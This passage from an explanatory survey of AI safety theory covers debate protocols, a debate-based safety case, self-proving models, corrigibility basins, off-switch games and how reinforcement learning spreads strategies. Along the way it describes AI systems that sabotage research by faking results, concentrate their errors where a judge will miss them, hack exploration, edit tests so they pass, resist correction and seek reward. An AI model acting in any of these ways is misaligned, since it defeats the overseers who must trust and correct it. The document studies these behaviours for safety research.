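- For every strategy of Alice's, some Bob of limited size keeps her average reward to at most P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

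So when Bob plays well, Alice loses reward in proportion to how often she is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. For 99% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels, the result requires that the assumptions about Alice's knowledge and about stability each fail on at most about one question in two million.

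The proof of the second half starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. While Alice's strategy can detect an average difference of more than δ between Bob's probabilities and the truth, the proof adjusts his probabilities by a step of gradient descent. A regret bound limits the number of adjustments to a multiple of 2^q/δ², after which Alice can gain almost nothing from Bob's remaining errors. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so the proof shows that a good Bob exists without giving a practical way to train him.

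This Bob can also be very large. His size is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. If the tree has five levels and each conclusion is the majority of five subclaims, all of them true, then ρ is 5/3, and the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ times n for 99% accuracy, before constant factors. The tree has only 3,125 claims at its lowest level, so people could check them all. A trained Bob might need far less computation than this upper bound.

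If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, she may lose. The second half of the theorem doesn't require stability, so unstable questions make the protocol less useful but not less safe. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

### Random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob checks whether her argument exceeds an agreed sensitivity ρ. If it does, she loses at once. If not, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

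Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting it do not, so checking one of them at random exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4. Li and colleagues proved that in general this probability is at least 1/ρ per level, or ρ^(−d) over d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates expose it with 99% probability. If each claim rests on 99 studies or similar subclaims, the full tree has about 9.5 billion claims at its lowest level.

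This guarantee holds for every question, while the prover-estimator theorem limits only the average error. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

Li and colleagues also proved that if people only give yes-or-no judgments, any such protocol needs a number of judgments at least proportional to ρ^d. In the argument about primes, a factor in any one of the ten ranges refutes the claim, so ρ is 10 and random checks save no work compared with checking every range. Mathematical proofs are usually like this, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

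### The safety case premise by premise

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute places the debate theorem in a larger argument. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. Operators then reset the data centre.

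The first premise is that the agent plays the debate game well. A theorem can show that an equilibrium exists with players of feasible size, but there is no proof that gradient descent finds it. A model might also engage in what researchers call exploration hacking, avoiding certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

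The second premise, that good play implies honesty, rests partly on theorems. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process in which judges examine every branch of every possible argument. A debate theorem can show that play at equilibrium gives nearly the same answers as this process, but it is an assumption that the process finds the truth. Judges may share a bias, and good research judgment may be hard to break down into arguments. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different branches, which the prover-estimator protocol does not detect.

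The safety case has a model simulate the human judge, which adds another possible source of error. An experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that an AI judge can be a poor substitute for a human one, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion.

According to the third premise, continued training keeps the agent honest while it is in use. Debates assess all its answers and actions, and developers update it after every k decisions. If the training objective were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system could be kept to a constant multiple of Dk√T over T decisions, where D is the most harm a single decision can do. If training still leaves a fraction ε′ of decisions wrong, this adds a constant multiple of Dε′T. With D = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, and ignoring constant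 factors, the two terms are 1,000 and 100 after 10,000 decisions. After 100 million decisions they are 100,000 and 1,000,000, so the remaining errors eventually contribute more to the bound. The bound also requires that the updates have low regret, which nobody has proved for large neural networks.

The fourth premise is that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. No theorem supports it. Developers would have to estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage requires and show that the agent is unlikely to take that many.

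### When a system can choose its errors

The debate theorem does not limit which answers are wrong. Suppose sabotage succeeds only if the agent gives wrong answers to three particular questions out of 10,000. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. But an agent that chooses its errors can get all three wrong and still answer 99.97% of the questions correctly.

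Training cannot penalise errors that the judge misses, so a hostile agent could confine its errors to those. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as a hostile and highly competent system could cause with it. A setting is low-stakes if serious harm would still require many errors under this assumption.

For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1% makes ten errors per run on average. If sabotage takes 30 errors and the errors occur independently, the chance of sabotage is about one in four million per run. But an agent that coordinates its errors could make none in two runs out of three and 30 in the third, with the same average. If developers know only the average, they can conclude that the chance of sabotage is at most 1% per run only if sabotage takes at least 1,000 errors. Retraining during a run could interrupt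 a series of errors, but only if the judge notices some of them.

Buhl and colleagues would also hold several debates about the final paper and use it only if it passes them all. If each debate independently misses a serious flaw 10% of the time, all five debates in a set of five will miss it once in 100,000 times. But a flaw that exploits a lasting bias of the judge could pass all five. A paper can also mislead with statements that are all true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes a similar point about debates, where a debater can influence how the judge interprets truthful evidence by choosing how to frame it.

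Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to low-stakes settings, and say that even there it is not strong with current techniques.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a broader objection from safety assurance, the field that certifies aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they review safety cases for advanced AI, including this one, and argue that these concentrate on whether a finished system is safe to deploy, while an established safety case follows a system from early design until its retirement. Aircraft, for example, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they passed tests. The criticism applies less to the debate proposal, whose main evidence concerns training, than to most of the others. But the proposal barely addresses earlier decisions, such as what data to train on or whether to build the system at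 all. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods can handle the complexity of general-purpose neural networks.

### Models that prove their own answers

When a computer program can check an answer, a much stronger guarantee is possible. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to give an answer and then convince a program called a verifier that it is correct. The verifier may ask the model several rounds of questions, an exchange called an interactive proof. The guarantee combines two properties:

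- The verifier is sound if it accepts a false answer with probability at most s. This must hold for every input and every possible prover, however powerful.
- The model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β, averaged over inputs from some distribution.

The model is therefore correct with probability at least β − s. More importantly, a user can check each answer separately. A hostile model could still withhold a proof when the user needs one most, but the verifier would almost always reject its false answers. This protection comes from the verifier alone, so it doesn't depend on how training went.

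In the experiment, a small model with 6.3 million parameters computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 42 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of coefficients 3 and −4, because 3 × 42 − 4 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 42 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, which equals 6, so none can be larger than 6. No false answer can pass this test, so s is zero.

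Amit and colleagues' main method, Transcript Learning, trains the model to reproduce examples of successful proofs. They proved that it yields a model that is (1 − ε)-self-proving, on average over training runs, from a number of examples proportional to

C²B²L²/ε²

Here C is the greatest number of tokens (pieces of text) that the prover sends, and L limits how fast the model's outputs change with its parameters. The theorem assumes that some parameters within distance B of the starting point make the model at least (1 − ε/2)-self-proving. Its other main assumption is that the probability of reproducing an example proof is a concave function of the parameters, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower peak. The proof shows that each training step follows, on average, the gradient of this probability, and that the verifier accepts with at least this probability. Halving ε or doubling the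 length of the proofs requires four times as many examples. Concavity does not hold in general for deep networks, so the theorem does not cover the model in the experiment.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
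| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second row shows that a model can give correct answers much more often than it can prove them. The verifier then rejects many correct answers, which makes the system less useful but no less safe. Training on some intermediate steps of the calculation nearly closed the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof, needed no example proofs but took millions of training steps. Amit and colleagues do not prove that this method converges.

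### A formal verifier or a human judge

A formal verifier requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for greatest common divisors but not for whether a research plan is safe. Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each ability. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that their approach relies on verifiers designed by hand, and studies verifiers that are trained networks. Such verifiers could cover more questions, but a developer would need separate evidence that they are sound.

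Many automatic checks used in training are not sound either. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Li and colleagues also point out that AI systems in slightly faulty training environments often edit the tests so that they always pass.

Nobody knows the value of s for a human judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts people with the verifier of the classical theory, an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Earlier guarantees for human judges, by the same researchers, assumed an idealised judge and independent rounds, but a person who misunderstands the question may make the same mistake in every round.

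The difference also affects which problems a judge can settle. In theory, a single prover can convince a formal verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even though most such problems have no known short proofs. These results depend on knowing the exact computation behind the answer. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that they could be adapted to human judgment, which would have to be readable like a program's code. Their lower bound on the number of judgments would not apply if researchers found another way to use more than a judge's yes-or-no answers.

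## Whether a nearly corrigible system corrects itself

In debate, an opponent and a judge look for a system's errors. A more hopeful idea is that a system with a few faults would itself help people find and remove them, making each version better than the last. Developers would then not need to get the first version exactly right.

The best-known argument for this comes from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he claimed that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time. He uses the word broadly. A corrigible agent accepts shutdown, but it also keeps its overseers informed, leaves them in control and helps them work out whether they built the right AI. The argument has five premises:

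1. The agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include a preference for being able to correct it.
2. These preferences are easy to predict. An agent can know that people want the off button to work, and that they dislike lies, without an accurate model of human values.
3. An agent with only a rough idea of what the overseer wants still knows that the overseer would like that idea to improve.
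4. When the agent designs a successor, it therefore aims at the overseer's preferences and not at its own distorted copy of them.
5. More capable agents predict people better, so each successor does this better than the last.

The fourth premise matters most. An ordinary goal-directed agent prefers successors that share its goals, so they inherit any mistake in those goals. Christiano compares the corrigible case to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead a walker back after a misstep, instead of on a balance beam. He also warns that some small changes to a mind could still stop it from correcting itself, and that the argument is "not at all formal".

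### The argument as a map

To make it formal, let dₙ be the distance of version n from full corrigibility, with zero meaning fully corrigible. The simplest map from one version to the next is

dₙ₊₁ = k dₙ + e

Here k is the share of the existing fault that remains after the overseers and version n have tried to remove it, plus any further fault that the existing fault causes, for example by hiding problems. The term e is the new fault that each redesign adds even when version n is perfect. It could come from errors in training or from situations that arise only at higher capability. Christiano's argument implies that k is below 1.

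If k is below 1, the distance approaches e/(1 − k) wherever it starts, because its gap from that value is multiplied by k with each version. With k = 0.5 and e = 0.02, a distance of 0.3 falls to 0.17, then 0.105, and eventually settles at 0.04. But with k = 0.95 and the same e, the limit is 0.4, so a system that starts at 0.3 gets worse even though k is below 1. If k is exactly 1, the distance grows by e with every version. If k is 1.1, a distance that starts at 0.04 passes 1 at version 17.

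When e is random with a fixed average, the same formula gives a Lyapunov drift condition, with d in place of V. The expected distance falls whenever d is greater than the average of e divided by (1 − k).

If k is below 1, this map's basin of attraction has no edge, so the system improves even from a terrible start. In reality a very incorrigible system would resist correction, so k should rise with d. Suppose k = 0.5 + d and e = 0.04. The map then has two resting points, 0.1 and 0.4. The basin of attraction ends at 0.4, since every start below that leads to 0.1 and from any start above it the distance grows without limit. If e rises above 0.0625, both resting points disappear and the distance grows without limit however good the first version is.

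Whether a basin exists thus depends on both e and k, and most of Christiano's premises concern k. He does discuss new errors that appear when developers combine AI systems into more powerful ones. He expects the combined system to correct these errors unless they are large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself, but he does not estimate how large that is. Rare large errors also matter, because even a small chance of leaving the basin with each version adds up over many versions.

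### When tests stop finding faults

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen argues that repeated testing and repair will soon remove the visible faults and then stop helping. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake, although their ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once they have fixed every leak they can see, success depends on understanding how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

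An honest AI would be of limited help, because it too can only guess how such experiences will change it. Repairs are also unreliable. The easiest repair in machine learning is to train against examples of the bad behaviour, which may remove the evidence of a problem without removing its cause.

A map with two faults shows how this could happen. Suppose a visible fault starts at 0.3 and halves with each version, while a hidden fault starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% per version. The total falls from 0.301 to 0.003 over the first ten versions, as it would in a real basin. It then rises and passes 1 at version 73. Developers who estimated k from the first few versions would get about 0.5 and expect the system to keep improving.

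Gillen considers this path almost certain to fail. He bases that estimate on imagining in detail the flaws that could pass every test and matter later, and he acknowledges that this method could be biased in either direction. His argument is a good reason to distrust early success, but it does not show how common such flaws are.

One reader asked Gillen why an AI could not notice a problem as it began and report it. Gillen accepted that this could happen, but he expects many of the changes to be too quick for that. A person who realises they do not endorse a habit usually realises it at once. Another reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, which gives a pastor time to step in, and Gillen agreed that stepping in sometimes works. How much warning a developer would get is an empirical question.

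Max Harms proposed a version of the basin in which corrigibility is the AI's only goal. He expects an almost-corrigible system to help its creators make it more corrigible, so k would depend on the engineers' skill as well as on the AI. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had tested his proposal.

### Many ways to drift

A separate dispute concerns the number of directions in which a system can change. Corrigibility is an attractor only if it pulls the system back from drift in every direction. If each direction has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 37% for 1,000 directions and about 0.005% for 10,000. With more than one direction, k becomes a matrix, and the system returns from every small disturbance only if all of the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches or shrinks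 particular directions, are less than 1 in size.

Defenders of the basin reply that the directions are not independent. The same reasoning would imply that an AI system could hardly keep any property, including being dangerous, since it could drift away from that too. A single cause can also act in every direction at once. For example, gradient descent lowers the loss of a network with billions of parameters, and an agent that understood corrigibility and wanted to keep it would reject any change it recognised as a threat to its corrigibility.

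Critics answer that gradient descent works because the loss measures the quantity that has to fall. Nobody has a comparable measure of corrigibility, so the process has to rely on the agent's own judgement, which learning can change. They also doubt that being nearly corrigible is enough. An agent might do whatever its overseer wants, except that it would never let a certain species of frog die out. It would pass almost any test, but it would resist attempts to remove this exception. Its d looks tiny if d measures ordinary behaviour, but its k in the direction of the exception is at least 1.

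We therefore can't conclude much from the number of dimensions alone. The basin needs one mechanism that covers every direction in which the system is likely to change, and the frog example shows that a general wish to help the overseer may not cover them all.

### Learning what people want

Roger Dearnaley makes a similar claim for value learning, in which an AI treats human preferences as something it must learn. In a reply to Gillen, he argued that an AI that wants to serve people's interests, and knows it is unsure what they are, has reason to ask questions, accept corrections and study human nature. He expects any sufficiently capable AI that is close enough to alignment to work this out for itself. As it became more capable, it would do more of the research, so progress could continue after human testers ran out of ideas. The process converges only if people and AI together keep making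 progress on average, which again means that k is below 1.

Gillen objected that a value learner stops deferring once it is confident. Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that its user wants it to finish a task, and each protest from the user is ten times as likely if the AI is wrong. Three protests reduce its confidence to about 50%. If it initially puts the chance that it is wrong at one in a trillion, it takes twelve protests to reach about 50%. Dearnaley replied that a good reasoner should react much sooner. If the evidence would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence under its current beliefs, it should look for an explanation it has missed.

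This answer assumes realizability, meaning that the AI can form the right hypothesis. If the AI gives the truth a probability of zero, no number of protests will raise it. Gillen wants corrigibility to survive this kind of design mistake. Christiano similarly worries that when a system infers its overseers' values, a slight difference between what it infers and what the overseers would conclude on reflection could make the system and its overseers adversaries.

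Wei Dai asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) whether the overseers' values would improve. People may put too much weight on a current ideology, avoid arguments against their beliefs or try dangerous new experiences without enough caution. If a corrigible AI follows such people, they and the AI together form a system with distorted values. Concluding that this system ends up somewhere good seems to require a basin of attraction around human values as well as one around corrigibility. But if there is a basin around human values, a value learner with slightly wrong values could also be safe, and corrigibility loses some of its advantage over value learning.

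According to one reply to Dai, the basin may be thick in some directions and thin in others. A careful enough AI might remove mistakes in its reasoning faster than it added new ones, because broad principles of good thinking are harder to get wrong than particular values. According to a second reply, corrigibility lowers the risk of making wrong values permanent. Dai answered that people with poor judgement about how to form their values could still make their own wrong values permanent, and that developers might find it easier to inspect what a value learner had learned about that judgement.

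A third reply suggested that there could be several stable outcomes. The AI would shape the society in which people grow up, and those people would then correct the AI. This process can settle wherever people no longer object, which might include a world where everyone spends their life stimulating their brain's pleasure centres. A proof that the system settles would therefore also have to show which stable outcome it reaches.

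### An assistant that waits for approval

Most theorems about corrigible agents concern agents that are corrigible from the start. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses an off-switch game in which an AI assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, a human either approves the action or turns the assistant off. The assistant and the human may both have incomplete information about the world.

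The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which Nayebi calls utility heads. The weights below are one invented choice that satisfies his conditions:

| Head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 otherwise | 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays as available as before, down to −1 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
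| Low impact | 0 if the action leaves other options open, down to −1 | 5 |
| Task | between −1 and +1 | 1 |

An assistant that does not wait loses 2 × 10 = 20 points on deference. It can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on truthfulness, low impact and the task together, and waiting already gets the best score for switch access, so an optimal assistant always waits. Lying loses 12 points and gains at most 7 on low impact and the task. If the smallest impact penalty is 0.5, an irreversible action loses at least 2.5 points and gains at most 2 on the task. In a single round, every optimal assistant therefore waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible actions, and only then pursues its task.

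Such an assistant can still do harm if the human approves bad actions. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent. His guarantee of net benefit assumes that the human turns the assistant off whenever the available evidence favours doing so.

Real developers would have to learn the heads from data. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or takes an irreversible action:

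P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

Each Δ is a safety margin, equal to the loss from a violation minus the gain it can bring. In the example, the margins are 20 − 19 = 1, 12 − 7 = 5 and 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. If both errors are 0.001, the bound is 1.6%. The abstract describes the model error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories, which a test on sample data cannot limit.

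The theorem for T rounds is much weaker. If γ is the discount factor, its bound contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1), which grows exponentially with T. The theorem also requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined size of all five heads. The third margin is smaller than the weight on low impact, and the combined size is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. This means the assistant must value a reward in the next round at less than about 11% of the same reward now. Over ten rounds, the sum then exceeds 430 million, so the bound gives no information unless the errors are at most a few billionths of the margins. The condition for net benefit over many rounds is even stricter. It holds only if the error is zero, because the task score cannot exceed its maximum.

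These theorems show that corrigibility persists, but not that a system moves toward it. When the assistant creates another agent, that agent receives the same five heads by construction. In terms of the map, k is 1 and e is zero, so a successor inherits a badly learned head unchanged. In the February 2026 version, Nayebi adds a low-impact penalty for changing the assistant's values, which applies to improvements as well as damage. The theorems also provide no way to restore an assistant whose values an attacker has overwritten.

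Nayebi also models gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Apart from random noise, each action either raises the meter or leaves it unchanged, so nothing in the model restores lost control on average. Even for runs without a failure, his bound on the chance that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds is 96%.

### Agents that keep their goals

Other theorems ask whether an agent would choose to change itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

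- If it uses the utility function it will have after the change, the change looks perfect and it goes ahead.
- If it uses its current function but ignores how the change would affect its later moves, it sees no difference and may make the change by accident.
- If it uses its current function and anticipates its later moves, it sees that its future self would stop trying to win, so it declines.

Everitt and colleagues proved that for the third kind of agent, every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying. The agent may still accept harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way. An earlier theorem had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is less reassuring because the agent might follow a different optimal policy.

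The theorem applies to good and bad goals alike, and the persistence of a bad goal is the problem that corrigibility should solve. But the theorem does support part of Christiano's argument, the "stay" claim, as it applies to the goal. If the agent's goal is to do what its overseer wants, it has reason to keep that goal while its knowledge of the overseer improves, since learning from experience does not count as self-modification in this model. The theorem does not prove that this knowledge improves, and it assumes an agent that plans perfectly.

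In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised a related problem for agents that act only when they can prove that the action meets their standards. Such an agent cannot predict every decision of a more capable successor, so it needs a general reason to trust it, such as a proof that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every S could therefore prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. So the agent cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same axioms. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation's axioms would be weaker than the last.

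A property "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to change it in their later selves or successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) avoid the obstacle by studying agents that weigh probabilities instead of looking for proofs. Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. It assumes that the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it and earns the same reward, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

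The proof is short because the agent makes all its decisions at once and never has to trust a later one. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it believes there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. It would do better to commit to green. Demski and colleagues obtain a tiling theorem for this agent by assuming that such traps don't occur, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. They present all their results as sketches.

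Tiling also concerns only what the agent prefers to do, so it does not rule out changes caused by training or mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes goal-preservation theorems as conditional results for idealised agents. It leaves open whether goals and constraints survive many updates in systems built on language models, where an update can also change the safeguards that check the next update.

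Existing measurements do not settle this either. Sahoo and colleagues require their self-improving systems to have a low drift index, intact explicit constraints and a limited risk of falling back to lower quality. All three requirements concern keeping what the system already has. To estimate k and e, a developer could plant faults of different sizes in several models, let each model help to train its successor and measure the faults that remain. If a fault of 0.3 became 0.17 and a fault of 0.1 became 0.07, k would be 0.5 and e would be 0.02. This experiment would test Christiano's claim directly, but only for faults that the developer knows how to measure.

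## What reinforcement learning makes more common in language models

Developers usually make a new version of a language model with more reinforcement learning, so this training strongly influences whether a fault shrinks or grows between versions. In simple models of this training, the behaviour with the highest reward provably takes over, whether or not anyone wants it.

### How a well-rewarded strategy spreads

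Suppose a language model has several strategies for a task, such as working out the answer or guessing. Strategy i has probability pᵢ and average reward rᵢ. The simplest update is the multiplicative-weights method with rewards in place of costs: each step multiplies pᵢ by exp(ηrᵢ), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling affects all strategies equally, so for any two of them

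ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) changes by η(rᵢ − rⱼ) per step

For example, suppose a strategy starts with probability 0.0001 and earns 0.1 more than the only alternative. Its log-odds start at ln(0.0001/0.9999), or about −9.2, and rise by 0.1 per step when η is 1. They reach zero, a probability of one half, after about 92 steps, and the probability reaches 99% after another 46.

When the steps are small, the same rule becomes

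change in pᵢ per step ≈ η pᵢ (rᵢ − R)

where R is the average reward over all the model's answers. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how a type of organism spreads when it reproduces faster than average. A strategy grows when its reward is above R and shrinks when its reward is below R. If we multiply each change by rᵢ and add them up, we find that R rises by about η times the variance of the rewards. The gap between R and the highest reward is therefore a Lyapunov function, and it keeps falling until only the best-rewarded strategies are left. This gives both a "reach" and a "stay" claim, as long as the best-rewarded strategy starts with a probability above zero.

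The target set in this theorem is the set of best-rewarded strategies, which is good only if the reward ranks good behaviour highest. If flattering answers earn 0.7 on average and candid ones earn 0.6, flattery takes over just as surely. (How far an imperfect reward can mislead training is a question with its own theorems.)

The equation also applies to a trait that many strategies share. If a fraction q of answers have the trait, and they earn g more reward on average than the others, q rises by about ηgq(1 − q) per step. With q = 20%, g = 0.1 and η = 1, that is 1.6 percentage points. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. If flattering answers tend to be longer and the grader gives longer answers higher rewards, training makes flattery more common.

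### Policy gradients

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a different update, the policy gradient. In a common version called GRPO, the training program samples a group of answers to the same question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. To analyse a simplified version, give each strategy a parameter θᵢ and make its probability proportional to exp(θᵢ), a rule called softmax. With two strategies, one of which has probability p and earns g more than the other, the log-odds change by

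2ηg p(1 − p) per step

The extra factor p(1 − p) appears because a rare strategy is seldom sampled, so training seldom reinforces it. In the example above, this factor is about 0.0001 at the start, and the strategy needs about 50,000 steps instead of 92 to reach one half. GRPO usually also divides the scores by their spread within the group, which can make a rare strategy grow faster.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests an equation of this form on the training of Beam, Reflection's 501-billion-parameter language model. Before reinforcement learning began, the researchers scored a few dozen groups of answers to measure how common each behaviour was and how much more reward it earned. They fitted a single constant to one completed run. A related equation for the reward itself then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between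 predicted and actual gains. A simpler prediction, based on the best of several attempts by the starting model, had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and Reflection used it to remove habits such as unnecessary formatting.

This is good evidence that the replicator picture is useful for real models, although a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained. The forecasts also work only for behaviours that the grader can detect and that already appear in the first samples. A strategy found in one answer in 10,000 would probably not appear in a few dozen groups. But Beam's training generated over 100 million attempts, so the strategy would come up about 10,000 times.

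Reflection also saw reward and quality diverge. In the first version of its training for conversation, a separate judge's ratings of the model peaked early and then collapsed, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The team fixed this with a stronger reward model and collected new human ratings every two weeks to catch such problems.

### The influence of the starting point

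If two strategies earn the same reward, policy gradients favour whichever was more common at the start, while multiplicative weights keep the ratio between them constant. Geodesic, a research group that studies how earlier training affects reinforcement learning, proves this for the softmax model. Both strategies have the same advantage over the average, but the more common one appears in more samples and so gets a larger update. Its lead over the other, measured as a ratio, keeps growing as long as some worse strategy remains.

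The effect can be large. Suppose a model solves a task in one way 6% of the time, solves it in another way 4% of the time, and fails the other 90% of the time. According to the equations, by the time training has reduced failures to 1%, the first way accounts for about 92% of the successes, up from 60%.

The two ways could also be two motives for the same behaviour. A model might complete a coding task to help the user or to get a high score. Geodesic considers an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought that produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Both patterns earn the same reward, so the same equations apply. Training ends with mostly aligned thinking if the aligned pattern starts at 6% and the misaligned one at 4%, and with mostly misaligned thinking if the numbers are swapped. An even split is the edge of the basin of attraction. The success rate rises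 identically in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward cannot tell which side of that edge the model started on.

Chance also affects the outcome, because real training uses a limited number of samples. When Geodesic simulated 20 runs from an even split between two strategies, with small batches and large steps, some runs ended with mostly one strategy and some with mostly the other. A developer could therefore get different motives from two runs of the same training program.

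A good starting point gives less protection when the bad strategy earns more. In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can honestly solve 80% of its tasks, while a hack that fools the grader always works. If the hack is rare at the start, the model learns the honest strategy first. With enough further training it switches to the hack, because in this model the highest reward always wins in the end. The delay depends heavily on the update rule. The table shows how many steps the hack takes to reach a probability of one half when the model otherwise always uses the honest strategy and η is 1:

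| Starting probability of the hack | Multiplicative weights | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 35 steps | 2,500 steps |
| One in a million | 69 steps | 2.5 million steps |

Under policy gradients, making the hack a thousand times rarer delays it a thousand times as long, which might be longer than training lasts. Under multiplicative weights, the same change only doubles the delay. Real networks follow neither rule exactly, because strategies share parameters, so changing one also changes others. Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. It cites experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who found similar effects in language models with a mixture of motives, but those models were artificial examples built for the experiments.

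### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model could earn high rewards in almost any task by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. In a well-known example, an AI playing a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect points. This was reward hacking without reward-seeking, because the AI had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because the grader would probably detect it is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its behaviour looks perfectly good.

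*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to examine when reward-seeking would come to dominate. In each training environment, the model answers either by reasoning about reward or by using habits specific to that environment. Both approaches improve with practice and can reach perfect scores. With a single environment, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts out sufficiently better than the habits or improves much faster.

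Progress in one training environment can carry over to others. For example, if 10% of the progress in each environment carries over to every other one, training on 101 equally hard environments at once makes learning 11 times as fast. Skill at guessing what graders want might carry over well, while a trick for one kind of puzzle might not carry over at all. If so, adding environments speeds up the learning of reward-seeking but not of the narrow tricks that compete with it. In the simulations, a greater variety of environments could make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Each tenfold drop in that probability multiplied the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

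The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the one that practice with ordinary habits never helps a reward-seeker. Its author also accepts that a reward-seeker could behave well outside training, for instance if it asked what a good grader would reward. The model predicts which kind of reasoning spreads but gives little indication of how much harm it would do.

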